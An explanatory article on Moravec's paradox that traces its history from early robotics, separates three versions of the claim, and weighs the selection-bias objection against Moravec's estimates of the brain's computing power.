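# Moravec's paradox and judging AI progress by human difficulty

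## What Moravec and his contemporaries observed

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers did well at arithmetic, logic and board games long before they could see, walk or handle objects as well as a small child. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who described it in the 1980s, as did several other artificial intelligence (AI) researchers. It struck them as odd because the order of difficulty is reversed for people. For example, nearly all adults can pick up a chess piece, but few play chess well.

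Chess shows the contrast within a single activity. Moravec (1991) wrote in *The Universal Robot* that Carnegie Mellon had recently produced two desk-sized computers that ranked among the hundred best players in the world, provided that somebody typed in the moves on a keyboard. Robotics could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine for finding the pieces on an ordinary board and moving them.

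### What machines could and could not do

Arithmetic was the extreme case. William Shanks published pi to 707 decimal places in 1873, after several years of calculating by hand, but a mistake had spoiled every digit after the 527th. In 1989, a computer calculated more than a billion places during a trial of a few months.

By 1965, reasoning programs had proved theorems in logic and geometry, solved calculus problems and played good checkers. Moravec rated such programs about as good and as fast as college freshmen. He roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable in perception, movement and common sense.

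Problems arose when researchers attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. A computer receives a good picture as about a million numbers, each giving the shade or color of one point, and nothing in the list marks which numbers belong to a teacup and which to the door behind it. Moravec (1984) recalled in *Robots That Rove* that the first programs, from about 1965, were not designed to solve this problem. Engineers gave them bright cubes on a dark tabletop instead. Even with this simpler task and more powerful computers than those that had handled chess and calculus, the programs only sometimes found and grabbed a block.

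Moravec recalled that in the early 1970s the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Technology Review's *Real-World Machines* (1968) was more positive, describing a camera, arm and computer that judged the size and position of blocks and stacked them into a tower without step-by-step instructions. The two accounts are compatible, since a system can succeed in a prepared setting and still be slow and fragile.

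Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Californian research institute SRI had running by about 1970, was good at planning but poor at vision. Its planning program, STRIPS, built plans from simple actions, each defined by its preconditions and effects. When the task was to push a block off a platform, STRIPS planned for the robot to find a wedge, push it against the platform, drive up it and push the block over the edge. Moravec still considered STRIPS unmatched in 1984. The vision system needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a room with clean walls and a few large, smooth objects, and the robot carried out its best-known plan only in pieces. By Moravec's account, the project's leaders had left vision and steering mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates, which suggests that they expected planning to be harder.

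AI's weaknesses in this period extended beyond perception and movement. Moravec noted that a medical diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

### The Stanford Cart

Moravec had learned how hard it was to make a robot see by working on the Stanford Cart, a small wheeled platform with a television camera. According to the history in Moravec (1980), *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot*, mechanical engineers at Stanford University built the Cart in the early 1960s, under a NASA contract, to study how somebody on Earth might steer a lunar rover. Moravec's doctoral project was to write a program that would run on a mainframe elsewhere and drive the Cart across a cluttered room using only the camera's pictures.

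In *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*, Moravec (1983) described the steps of a run. The Cart stopped and slid its camera along a track about half a meter long, taking nine pictures. The program picked out about 30 distinctive patches in the middle picture, typically high-contrast corners, and searched for them in the other eight. Near objects shift more between pictures than distant ones, so the program could calculate each patch's distance from the size of its shift. It then planned a path well clear of everything it had located, drove the Cart forward somewhat less than a meter, and took nine more pictures. By finding the old patches again, it could work out how far the Cart had moved, which seldom exactly matched the distance commanded.

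Each of these steps took 10 to 15 minutes. A course of 20 meters, with three or four swerves, took about five hours, as long as the batteries lasted. Moravec divided the time for a step into three roughly equal parts: capturing the pictures, finding and matching the patches, and everything else, including the planning. Poor equipment caused some of the delay, because the program had to capture 30 raw images to assemble one clean picture. But most of the work came before the program decided where to go. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, found the same in Shakey and in a French robot, Hilare, where perception and building a model of the surroundings took much of the computing, while planning took relatively little.

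In test runs, the Cart's program never missed a chair, but about half the time it missed the trees and boulders Moravec had made from clean white cardboard, because their blank faces offered no corners to match. In an outdoor run, the program was so slow that shadows moved up to half a meter between steps, and because it favored sharp edges, it had been using the shadows' edges as landmarks. The Cart drove into one of the cardboard boulders during that run.

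A large white shape in the open is very easy for a person to see, and a chair, with its legs and gaps, is if anything more complicated. So the order of difficulty differed between humans and the machine *within* perception, as well as between perception and reasoning. Moravec thought that modest changes to the program would have fixed most of these faults. By 1984 a successor named Neptune could cross a room in under an hour, five times as fast as the Cart. The Cart is good evidence of what was hard for computers of the 1970s, but much weaker evidence that the same things must be hard for machines in general.

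### Who wrote what, and when

The idea behind Moravec's paradox is older than the book that made it famous. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, called it a "myth" in a history of the field's disputes and placed its origin between 1955 and 1965 (Newell, 1983). In those years one group of researchers worked on games, theorems and puzzles, while another worked on recognizing letters, speech and pictures. The first group thought recognition was intellectually shallow. Newell wrote that this attitude led to the belief that higher human reasoning was fairly easy to automate and that the abilities humans share with other animals were very difficult to automate. He mentioned no measured comparison of the two kinds of task.

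Moravec developed his version over several years. In an appendix to his 1980 thesis, he had already used the examples of birds and octopuses to argue that moving about in the world encourages intelligence. The contrast between quick success at games and theorems and slow progress with blocks was in print by 1984. The best-known wording is from his book *Mind Children* (1988), where he wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance from computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to equip them with "the skills of a one-year-old" in perceiving things and moving about. He attributed the difference to evolution, since seeing and moving are ancient skills and abstract thought is a recent one. His claim was narrower than its reputation suggests, because he was comparing a few named tasks on the machines of the day and did not propose a rule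 that whatever is hard for people will be easy for computers.

Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had published a related idea two years earlier, in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the late 1960s, Minsky and a colleague, Seymour Papert, set out to build a robot that could play with children's blocks. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs. One program found the edges of the blocks. Others used touch sensors in the fingertips to check whether a block was where the camera had located it, and still others checked that each planned step had happened. The book's section *Easy Things Are Hard* reports that many everyday problems proved far more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard. Minsky's example is the rule that a builder should not take a block out of the tower to put it on top. Children learn this rule quickly, but someone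 had to work out how to build it into a machine.

Minsky concluded that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." An earlier section, *The World of Blocks*, gives part of the reason. Small children spend weeks learning to stack blocks, but as adults they have forgotten learning it, so the skill seems like common sense. Minsky's claim is therefore broader than Moravec's, since it covers planning and common sense as well as sight and touch. It is also a claim about how poorly people can report on their own abilities.

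Rodney Brooks, another MIT roboticist, turned the observation into a research program. Shakey and the Cart had both sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned inside the model, and then acted, always in that order. Brooks objected that this had worked only slowly, and only in places where researchers had arranged things to suit the robot and almost nothing moved. In Brooks's view, most of what people do all day is routine activity in a changing world and involves little problem-solving. Brooks proposed starting with complete robots that sensed and acted in ordinary surroundings, with perception tied closely to action and no full internal model, and leaving reasoning for later. In a 2002 book, Brooks recalled that early AI researchers had in effect defined intelligence as "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging".

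The slogan came last, in 1994, when the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *The Language Instinct* that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". People often credit this to Moravec, but the wording is Pinker's, and it makes a stronger claim than the sentence from *Mind Children*. Pinker's examples of things that are easy for people but hard for machines were recognizing a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. Answering a question has since become a different case from the others because of language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and which people can use to answer questions, write prose or produce computer code.

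### What "hard" and "easy" mean

All of these statements depend on the words *hard* and *easy*, which can mean several things. Human difficulty can be measured by the share of people who fail at a task or by the time people need to do it. Shanks's calculation was difficult by both measures. Copying out a thousand addresses is difficult only by the second, since it takes hours but almost anyone can do it. Both measures also depend on who attempts the task. A grandmaster may need only seconds to solve a chess problem that most adults can't.

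A third, looser sense of difficulty is felt effort, the strain a person notices while doing something. Minsky had this sense in mind, but felt effort is a poor measure of what a task requires. Stacking blocks demands as much of the hand and eye at forty as at two, though it no longer feels like an effort. Papert had made a similar complaint about debates over AI in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a reply to a philosopher who doubted that computers could think. He considered settling questions about machines by introspection the most insidious habit in the discussion.

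Machine difficulty is how hard a task is for AI systems at a given date. It can be measured by their failure rate or by the computing power, data and research that success requires. Computer chess rose from a rating of 800 in 1956, a level that Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, labelled "infant", to over 2700, world-champion level, in 1997. By then, programs examined ten million times as many sequences of moves. By failure rate, chess was extremely hard for machines in 1956 and easy in 1997, but the second measure includes the forty years of work that success required.

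Tasks can also be set in closed or open domains. A closed domain, such as chess or arithmetic, has fixed rules and results that anybody can check. An open domain lacks one or both. Crossing a crowded room is open, and so is treating a patient if the program can't assume that the patient is a person. Early AI researchers worked in closed domains partly by choice. In a paper written in about 1948, the mathematician Alan Turing considered giving a thinking machine cameras, microphones and loudspeakers, and judged it a tremendous undertaking. As Brooks recounts, Turing settled on games and codebreaking as the best places to start because "they require little contact with the outside world". AI programs later did better at chess, which is in the kind of domain Turing had recommended for its convenience, than at picking up blocks.

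That history leaves open whether the pattern Moravec described holds beyond the few tasks and the generation of computers that suggested it. Another open question is whether people misjudge an AI system when they rate it by how much effort its tasks would take a person, and if so, whether they overestimate or underestimate it.

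## Three versions of the claim and the problem of selected examples

The name "Moravec's paradox" now covers at least three claims. The computation claim, which is closest to what Moravec wrote, is that perception and movement need far more computation than reasoning from fixed rules, as in arithmetic, logic or chess. The reversal claim, the popular version, is that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. The non-correspondence claim is weaker, and is only that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines.

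The three versions are easy to confuse because the same examples seem to illustrate all of them. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives a typical pair. Most people would struggle to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but almost anyone can draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at identifying the cats until the 2010s. A reader might conclude that vision takes more computing than arithmetic, that the order of difficulty for computers is the reverse of the order for people, or only that the two orders can differ. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, distinguished these claims. He wrote that difficulty for people "at best weakly correlates" with difficulty for AI, and he reserved the name "Moravec's paradox" for the narrower observation about formal reasoning, perception and motor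 skills.

Other writers have been less careful, partly because all three claims contradict the same mistaken belief. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) called the belief that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" a fallacy that has influenced AI since the field began, and offered Minsky's "easy things are hard" as the correction. But one can reject the belief without accepting the reversal claim, because difficulty for people and difficulty for machines may be largely unrelated rather than opposite.

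### Four tasks

The claims lead to different conclusions about the same few tasks. In the table below, "hard" for people means that most people fail or need a long time.

| Task | For people | Computing-cost claim | Reversal claim | Non-correspondence claim | Machines' record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Easy | Easy | Hard | Could be either | Easy |
| Folding a shirt | Easy | Hard | Hard | Could be either | Hard for decades |
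| Long multiplication | Hard | Easy | Easy | Could be either | Easy |
| Predicting stock prices | Hard | No prediction | Easy | Could be either | Hard |

Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so a simple program can check every possible game. The computing-cost claim correctly predicts that the game is easy for a machine, since it is formal reasoning on a very small scale. But children play it well, so the reversal claim wrongly predicts that it is hard for a machine. Both claims correctly predict that long multiplication is easy for a machine and that the shirt is hard, since it has no fixed shape and looks different every time somebody drops it on a table.

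Very few people can reliably predict stock prices, so the reversal claim implies that it should be easy for a machine, which is wrong. The computing-cost claim has no clear implication here, because predicting prices is neither a matter of seeing and moving nor one of reasoning from fixed rules. Much of the difficulty is that the relevant information is missing, which a faster computer does not fix, or that other traders have already acted on it.

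The reversal claim is therefore right about two of the four tasks, roughly as someone who held the non-correspondence claim would expect. But this score is not evidence, because the list contains exactly one task of each type. The reversal claim would have been right about all four tasks if the list had been folding a shirt, long multiplication, walking and chess.

### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks the paradox owes its reputation to lists of the latter kind. His *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026) begins with how one would test the reversal claim. A researcher would sample tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. If the claim were true, the points would slope downward. The problem is the first step, because someone has to choose which tasks to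 include.

Narayanan sorted tasks into a two-by-two table by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright an image is. Programmers solve thousands of these every day, and nobody writes about it. Many others are hard for both, such as identifying hit songs, predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered ancient script. Researchers have made so little progress on these that they seldom discuss them either. Narayanan also put thousands of NP-complete problems in this cell, and he sees strong mathematical reasons to expect that they will never be easy for AI. Researchers generally work on approximate versions instead.

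Researchers concentrate on the other two cells, the surprising ones, for good reasons. Narayanan's example of a task that is easy for people but hard for AI is playing soccer. Such tasks make good tests of progress because people show that the skill is possible and machines do not yet have it. His example of the opposite is searching the web, which companies invest in heavily because a machine that does what people can't is very useful. But this selection means that, among the tasks researchers discuss, those that are easy for people are hard for AI and vice versa, whatever the relationship is among tasks in general.

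To see the size of the effect, suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each cell, and researchers discuss all of the surprising ones but only one in five of the dull ones.

| For people | For AI | Example | All tasks | Tasks researchers discuss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | Tic-tac-toe | 25 | 5 |
| Easy | Hard | Soccer | 25 | 25 |
| Hard | Easy | Web search | 25 | 25 |
| Hard | Hard | Stock prices | 25 | 5 |
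| | | **Correlation** | **0** | **about −0.67** |

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. Here it is positive when tasks that are harder for people tend to be harder for AI, and negative when they tend to be easier for AI. In a table as symmetrical as this one, it equals the share of tasks on which people and AI match minus the share on which they differ. Among all 100 tasks, people and AI match on half and differ on half, so the correlation is 0. Among the 60 tasks that researchers discuss, people and AI match on 10 and differ on 50, so the correlation is 10/60 − 50/60, or about −0.67, even though the tasks and the machines are the same.

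The same habit can hide a positive relationship. Suppose instead that 40 tasks are easy for both humans and machines, 40 are hard for both, and only 10 fall in each surprising cell. The true correlation is then 0.6, so human difficulty would be quite a good guide to machine difficulty. If researchers still discuss every surprising task but only one in five unsurprising ones, the discussed tasks include 16 that match and 20 that differ, and their correlation is about −0.11. A person who knew only those tasks would get the direction of the relationship wrong.

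Statisticians call this sort of effect Berkson's paradox. If talent and good looks are unrelated in the population, but becoming a celebrity takes a good deal of one or the other, talented celebrities will tend to be less good-looking than other celebrities. The negative relationship comes entirely from how celebrities are selected.

Some of Narayanan's examples are open to dispute. In the comments at AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published the essay, one reader objected that soccer is difficult to learn and so is hard for most people, whereas searching the web is easy for anyone who can read and has enough time. The reader accused Narayanan of conflating tasks that take long practice, tasks that take a lot of time, and tasks that are merely unpleasant. The complaint is fair, and it shows that a task's cell can depend on how one measures difficulty. For example, kicking a ball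 around with friends belongs in a different cell from playing for a professional club. But the selection argument does not depend on these examples, because many other tasks are easy for both people and AI or hard for both.

### Selection in today's tests

Test designers sometimes select examples deliberately. ARC Prize, the organization behind a well-known series of abstract puzzles for AI systems called ARC-AGI, designs them to be "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". For the second version, it removed puzzles that programs had solved in a 2020 contest, since brute-force search might be enough for them. It also tested the remaining puzzles on people to check that at least two of them could solve each one within two attempts. The designers thus kept only puzzles from one cell of Narayanan's table, those that are easy for people and hard for machines. This is a sensible way to look for gaps in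 what AI can do, but the gap between people and machines on such a test can't be used as evidence for the reversal claim, because the designers chose the puzzles to produce it.

A 2026 analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab shows how much the choice of tests can matter. The analysts used scores from published tests to place AI models and groups of people on a single scale of ability. They started with 38 tests and left out eight on which human and AI difficulty did not match well. The groups of people then ranked in the expected order, with average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, experts in the relevant field at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. When the analysts put the eight tests back, average people ranked above the experts.

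The average person's ability was overestimated because most of the scores came from tests of common sense, which counted as very difficult because AI models had done badly on them. The experts and generalists had mostly taken hard science tests, for which there were no average-person scores. When the analysts filled the gaps with estimates, most of the expert groups moved back above the average person, although the average person's score still looked too high. Leaving out the eight tests was also a form of selection, but in the opposite direction from the one Narayanan describes. The analysts kept tests on which human and AI difficulty roughly agreed, which made a positive relationship more likely.

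### Has anyone tested it?

Narayanan also complains that nobody had tested the paradox, although well-known researchers, TED talks and popular videos repeat it as fact. He concluded that it is really about what the AI community finds worth working on. Newell, who called an early form of the idea a myth in 1983, had likewise traced it to how researchers divided the tasks among themselves. Narayanan doubts that reasoning is a separate skill at which machines excel and thinks the paradox has misled forecasters, but the selection argument depends on neither point.

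The complaint is largely justified for the reversal claim. The best candidate for a broad, neutral list of tasks comes from labor economics. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. Nobody picked those tasks because they would surprise AI researchers. Management, science and engineering jobs were the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs the least, as a believer in the paradox would predict.

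But Schaal built the prediction into the scores. Language models rated the tasks on four features that in theory should make them easier or harder to automate. One of these, how widely people differ in their performance, was a stand-in for Moravec's paradox. The resulting index has a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier one, for which GPT-4 and human annotators had also judged tasks from their descriptions, so the ratings are fairly consistent. But neither index measures whether a machine succeeded at a task, so Schaal's study applies the paradox to the labor market without testing it.

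Direct measurements exist for narrower sets of tasks, and some point the other way. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) reports average correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between people and three AI models on puzzles of the same kind.

Testing the claim across all tasks is also difficult because nobody knows how to count tasks. Multiplying three-digit numbers and multiplying four-digit numbers might be one task or two. If every length of number counts separately, the list could consist almost entirely of arithmetic, and machines would look superhuman at nearly everything. The same machines would look helpless if every object that a hand can pick up counted as a separate task. A correlation over all tasks therefore has no definite value until somebody specifies how to draw the sample. This is a problem for Narayanan's opponents and equally for anyone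 who says that the true correlation is zero.

### Memorable examples

An earlier version of the objection, from an online forum, attributed belief in the paradox to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. A computer that beats a grandmaster but can't pick up the pieces makes a better story than one that can add 2 and 3 or one that fails to forecast a war. So people remember the surprising cases and come to think they are typical.

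Narayanan's version is harder to correct for than a bias in people's memories, which a careful search of the published research would fix. If researchers seldom work on the dull tasks, the published research has the same bias, and reading more of it will not help.

The forum version also went further, concluding that human and machine difficulty are neither aligned nor opposed and that the correlation between them should be close to zero. On this view, Moravec's examples show that a task easy for a person may be hard for a computer, but they give no reason to *expect* it to be hard. This reading of the examples is sound, but the estimate of zero is not, because a biased set of examples can come from tasks with no correlation, as in the first made-up case above, or from tasks with a strong positive one, as in the second. Showing that the examples are biased removes the evidence for a negative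 correlation and leaves the true value unknown.

Erdil rejected the idea that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. In his view, the brain works on much the same principles as artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, so one would expect some positive correlation. He thinks natural selection has obscured it by improving some human skills much more than others. His argument is theoretical and, as he acknowledged, speculative, but it shows that one can accept the selection argument without accepting that the correlation is zero.

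### How wide is the human range?

One reply in the forum discussion questioned whether a single scale of difficulty makes sense. The computation that different tasks need varies by many factors of ten. Within any one kind of task, the commenter suggested, the range from easy to very difficult for people may span a factor of ten or less. The range of tasks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for the machines of a given year may be just as narrow. Two such narrow ranges on so long a scale will seldom overlap, so most tasks that people can do will be either far below or far above the machines' limit.

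The commenter illustrated this with two scales on which each full step multiplies the difficulty by ten. In recognizing objects, people might find a task at 8 easy and a task at 9 difficult. In manipulating symbols in their heads, they might find a task at 0.5 (about three items) easy and a task at 1.5 (about thirty) very difficult. Suppose that the computers of some year can manage anything up to 5 on both scales. They will fail at the visual tasks, since even the easier one is a thousand times too demanding, and they will do the symbolic tasks with far more power than they need. Anyone who compares the easy visual task with the difficult symbolic one will see the order of difficulty completely reversed between people and computers. Within each scale, though, tasks with higher numbers are harder for both.

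If this is right, most tasks near the limits of human ability really would be either trivial or impossible for a given machine, so memory and research fashion would not fully explain the reversal. It still would not be a law about difficulty, because it would depend on where the machines' limit happened to lie between two kinds of task. As computers improved, that limit would pass through the human range for one kind of task after another, and each time, tasks that had been impossible for machines would become trivial within a short period.

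The history of AI supports this for some tasks and not for others. Chess is the clearest exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program to play at the level of a human beginner to 1957, and the highest computer rating passing the highest human rating to 2006, about 49 years later. Most of that improvement came from a ten-million-fold increase in search, which is seven factors of ten. The commenter had suggested one at most.

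Image recognition fits the reply better. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a test that allows five guesses at the main object in an image. Programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, but only three more to reach that of a trained one. The best models also moved quickly from average to expert level on technical and scientific tests, passing average people in late 2022 and experts in 2025, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab.

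These comparisons are rough. The chess figure covers the range from a beginner to the best player in history, while the image figure compares a practiced person with an unpracticed one. A wider range takes longer to cross. Years are also a poor measure of computing, because hardware and budgets grew much faster in some periods than in others. Still, the chess result is enough to show that the human range is not always narrow.

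### Does the objection reach Moravec's own claim?

Several readers of Narayanan's essay thought he had attacked a claim Moravec never made. One wrote at AI as Normal Technology that the paradox was never meant to be exhaustive. It only pointed out the irony that a simple computer can play chess and do sums, while filling a dishwasher or walking on an uneven path is hard for it. On this reading, the paradox is that difficulty is reversed for *some* tasks, and a few good examples are enough to prove it. The selection argument doesn't refute this modest claim. But the claim also doesn't help predict whether difficulty will be reversed for the next task, which is what most people want the paradox for.

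Another reader argued that the paradox compares physical reality with abstractions and was never about tasks in general. The position on a chessboard fits into 32 bytes, since each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, and half a byte is enough to record which. The reader wrote that billions of gigabytes would not be enough to describe the full physical state of a flower. These figures exaggerate a real difference. A robot can pick a flower without knowing the position of every molecule, and chess is difficult because a game can continue in an enormous number of ways, which the size of the board's description does not measure.

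Still, the reader was right about what kind of claim Moravec was making. His claim about computation compares two groups of tasks, so it does not depend on a correlation across all tasks. Adding back the uninteresting cells of Narayanan's table therefore does little to weaken it. Tic-tac-toe is a formal task that needs little computation, which fits the claim, and predicting stock prices belongs to neither group.

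Two of Narayanan's other examples show that not every perceptual task takes more computing than every formal one. Measuring the brightness of an image is a kind of perception that takes almost no computing, while large NP-complete problems, which are purely formal, can be too hard for any computer to solve. So the claim has to compare what it takes to see and move as well as an ordinary adult with what it takes to reason as well as people do.

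Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared vision with arithmetic by the computing power each requires, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). From thirty years of computer vision research, he estimated that a machine needs about 1 MIPS to follow a white line, 100 to follow a road, and 10,000 to find objects in a cluttered scene at a useful speed. He put a person's capacity for general calculation at less than a millionth of one MIPS. By these figures, finding objects in clutter takes more than ten billion times as much computing power as matching a person at arithmetic. The estimates are rough, but no plausible bias in the choice of examples would produce a gap of that size.

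Much of the gap comes from how badly people do arithmetic. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) described tens of billions of nerve cells working to process one digit per second. Formal reasoning can also take a lot of computing power when people set a higher standard. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on special chips that Moravec rated as equal to about 3 million MIPS for chess, or 300 times his figure for finding objects in clutter. He did not see this as a problem, because he put the whole human brain at 100 million MIPS and thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of that to the game. But anyone comparing reasoning with perception has to choose a level of play as well as a game, because beating a beginner at chess seems to take little computing power, while beating Kasparov took more than most of the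 vision tasks on Moravec's list.

Moravec also did not always compare kinds of task so carefully. In the 1998 article he pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He described growing computer power as a flood that covered the lowest ground first. Height stands for how *good* people are at something, so machines should overtake them first wherever they are weakest. That is very close to the reversal claim, and the same counterexample applies. People are very weak at predicting stock prices, so this should be among the first tasks at which machines overtake them.

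## Why seeing and moving might be harder to build than reasoning

Moravec used evolution to explain why seeing and moving might need far more computing than formal reasoning. In a passage of *Mind Children* that Narayanan quotes, he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". He called abstract thought "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, that people have not yet mastered. He thought it was "not all that intrinsically difficult", though it seems difficult when people do it.

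Later writers have tried to fix or replace this explanation. Some attribute the difficulty to knowledge that people have but can't put into words, and others to a shortage of data that robots could learn from.

### The evolutionary argument

Moravec's argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for far longer than on abstract reasoning.
2. Longer selection has produced better mechanisms.
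3. Better mechanisms are harder for engineers to match.
4. These mechanisms work without conscious effort, so people mistake the tasks for easy ones.

Seeing and moving are ancient, but the age of reasoning is less clear. Narayanan suspects that reasoning builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, and that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the rest. Moravec similarly thought reasoning worked only because older, unconscious knowledge supported it. Elsewhere in *Mind Children* he wrote that a novice can manage with conscious thought alone, while a master draws on the old, specialized parts of the brain. If so, only a beginner's slow, step-by-step reasoning would be new. Expert reasoning would be partly as old as vision, and the evolutionary argument would give no reason to expect it to be easy for machines.

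There is also reason to doubt that long selection produces good design. Erdil points out that basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. The example isn't perfect, because much of the difficulty in communicating well is in working out what somebody means. But it shows that a skill's age alone doesn't make it well designed, since there may have been little selection pressure to improve it. Evolution may also have found the best possible design early, in which case the remaining hundreds of millions of years added nothing. On the other hand, Erdil notes that selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely valuable to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to become common in a laboratory.

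Engineers also don't have to copy a natural mechanism to match its results. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second and was not designed to form strategies as people do. A car has no legs but is faster on a road than any animal. So a good natural mechanism makes a task hard for machines only if there is no easier way to get the same results. Roboticists have looked for an easier way to handle objects in ordinary rooms since the 1960s, and their failures are evidence, though not proof, that none exists.

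Finally, practice alone can make some skills feel effortless, even recent ones. Most literate adults read a street sign without trying, but writing is only a few thousand years old. Moravec's account better explains why arithmetic feels hard. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he compared calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. The ripples are possible only when the pool is calm, and people calm it, imperfectly, by concentrating hard.

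### Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power

Moravec also had a numerical argument that does not depend on how the brain evolved. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that while working on computer vision in the early 1970s, he found the laboratory's mainframe far too slow for even this basic job, let alone the work of a whole nervous system. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec set out to estimate how much computing a brain does.

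The best-known version is in Moravec's 1998 article on computer hardware and the brain. The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion before it sends signals to the brain. Robot vision programs do a similar job, so Moravec compared the two. About a million nerve fibers each send a signal about one patch of the image roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to compute one such signal.

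- **Retina:** 100 instructions × 1 million patches × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- **Whole brain:** about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

Moravec then asked when such a computer would be cheap enough to put in a robot, which he took to mean about $1,000. In the late 1990s, computer performance seemed to be doubling every year. He extended the trend and concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. That date was only for the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with this much computing power to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050.

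Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and improving computer performance as water flooding it. The peaks are the skills that have long mattered for survival, and the water rises everywhere because a computer can apply its power to any task. In 1998 he expected the water to cover even the peaks within another fifty years.

The weakest part of the estimate is the step from the retina to the whole brain. By his own account, Moravec got 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second in the 1970s by counting the brain's switching operations. In the mid-1980s he got 10<sup>13</sup> by scaling from the retina by number of nerve cells, and in the 1990s he got 10<sup>14</sup> by scaling by volume, because cells in the brain tend to be larger than cells in the retina. His 1998 article gives 100 million nerve cells for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by that ratio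 would cut the estimate to a hundredth. Moravec called the method "a risky extrapolation" in 2000.

Moravec also cited Deep Blue to support the figure, but that check depends on his guess about how much of a brain's power Kasparov could apply to chess, which nobody had measured. Erdil offers better support, having counted connections between nerve cells instead and estimated 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, a range with Moravec's figure at the bottom.

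The estimate suggests that part of the paradox was an accident of funding. According to Moravec, AI programs from 1960 to 1990 ran on computers of about 1 MIPS, a thousandth of what he thought was needed to match a retina. Computing became much cheaper, but laboratories used the savings to buy more and cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Chess was the exception because it was so prestigious that computer companies donated time on their largest machines and engineers built special chips for it. People who compared chess programs with robots were therefore often comparing a supercomputer with a machine that, by Moravec's reckoning, had less computing power than an insect.

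Early computers looked more powerful than they were because people judged them by arithmetic, the task at which human brains are least efficient. Moravec imagined a human brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. It would calculate a million times as fast as an early computer. People kept overestimating the machines until researchers tried to make robots see.

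A lack of computing power does not seem to be the only obstacle to building capable robots. Erdil estimates that the H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, roughly matches the brain in raw processing power. By that estimate, Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly good, although an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Yet no robot with an ordinary adult's skill at handling objects appeared along with the chip.

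Robot developers have not used all the computing they could. Epoch AI found, in data running to mid-2025, that the largest models for handling objects typically used about 1% as much computing in training as the leading AI models in other fields. It concluded that computing power did not seem to be holding developers back, which suggests that something else is scarce. This does not test Moravec's estimate directly, because he was calculating how fast a machine must run while it works, not how much computing it needs to learn.

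### Erdil's repaired version

Erdil agrees with Moravec that evolution made some skills hard to imitate, but he thinks it did so by improving how the brain learns. He estimates the brain's computing power from its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which number about 100 trillion. Each one fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and each firing does about as much work as one multiplication and one addition. That gives a range of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second.

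Erdil then compares the brain with the genome. If recording the strength of one synapse takes one byte, the whole brain holds about 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter takes two bits and the whole genome takes about 750 megabytes. (He gives 400 megabytes, which would strengthen his case.) The brain therefore holds more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome, so the genome can't list all the brain's connections.

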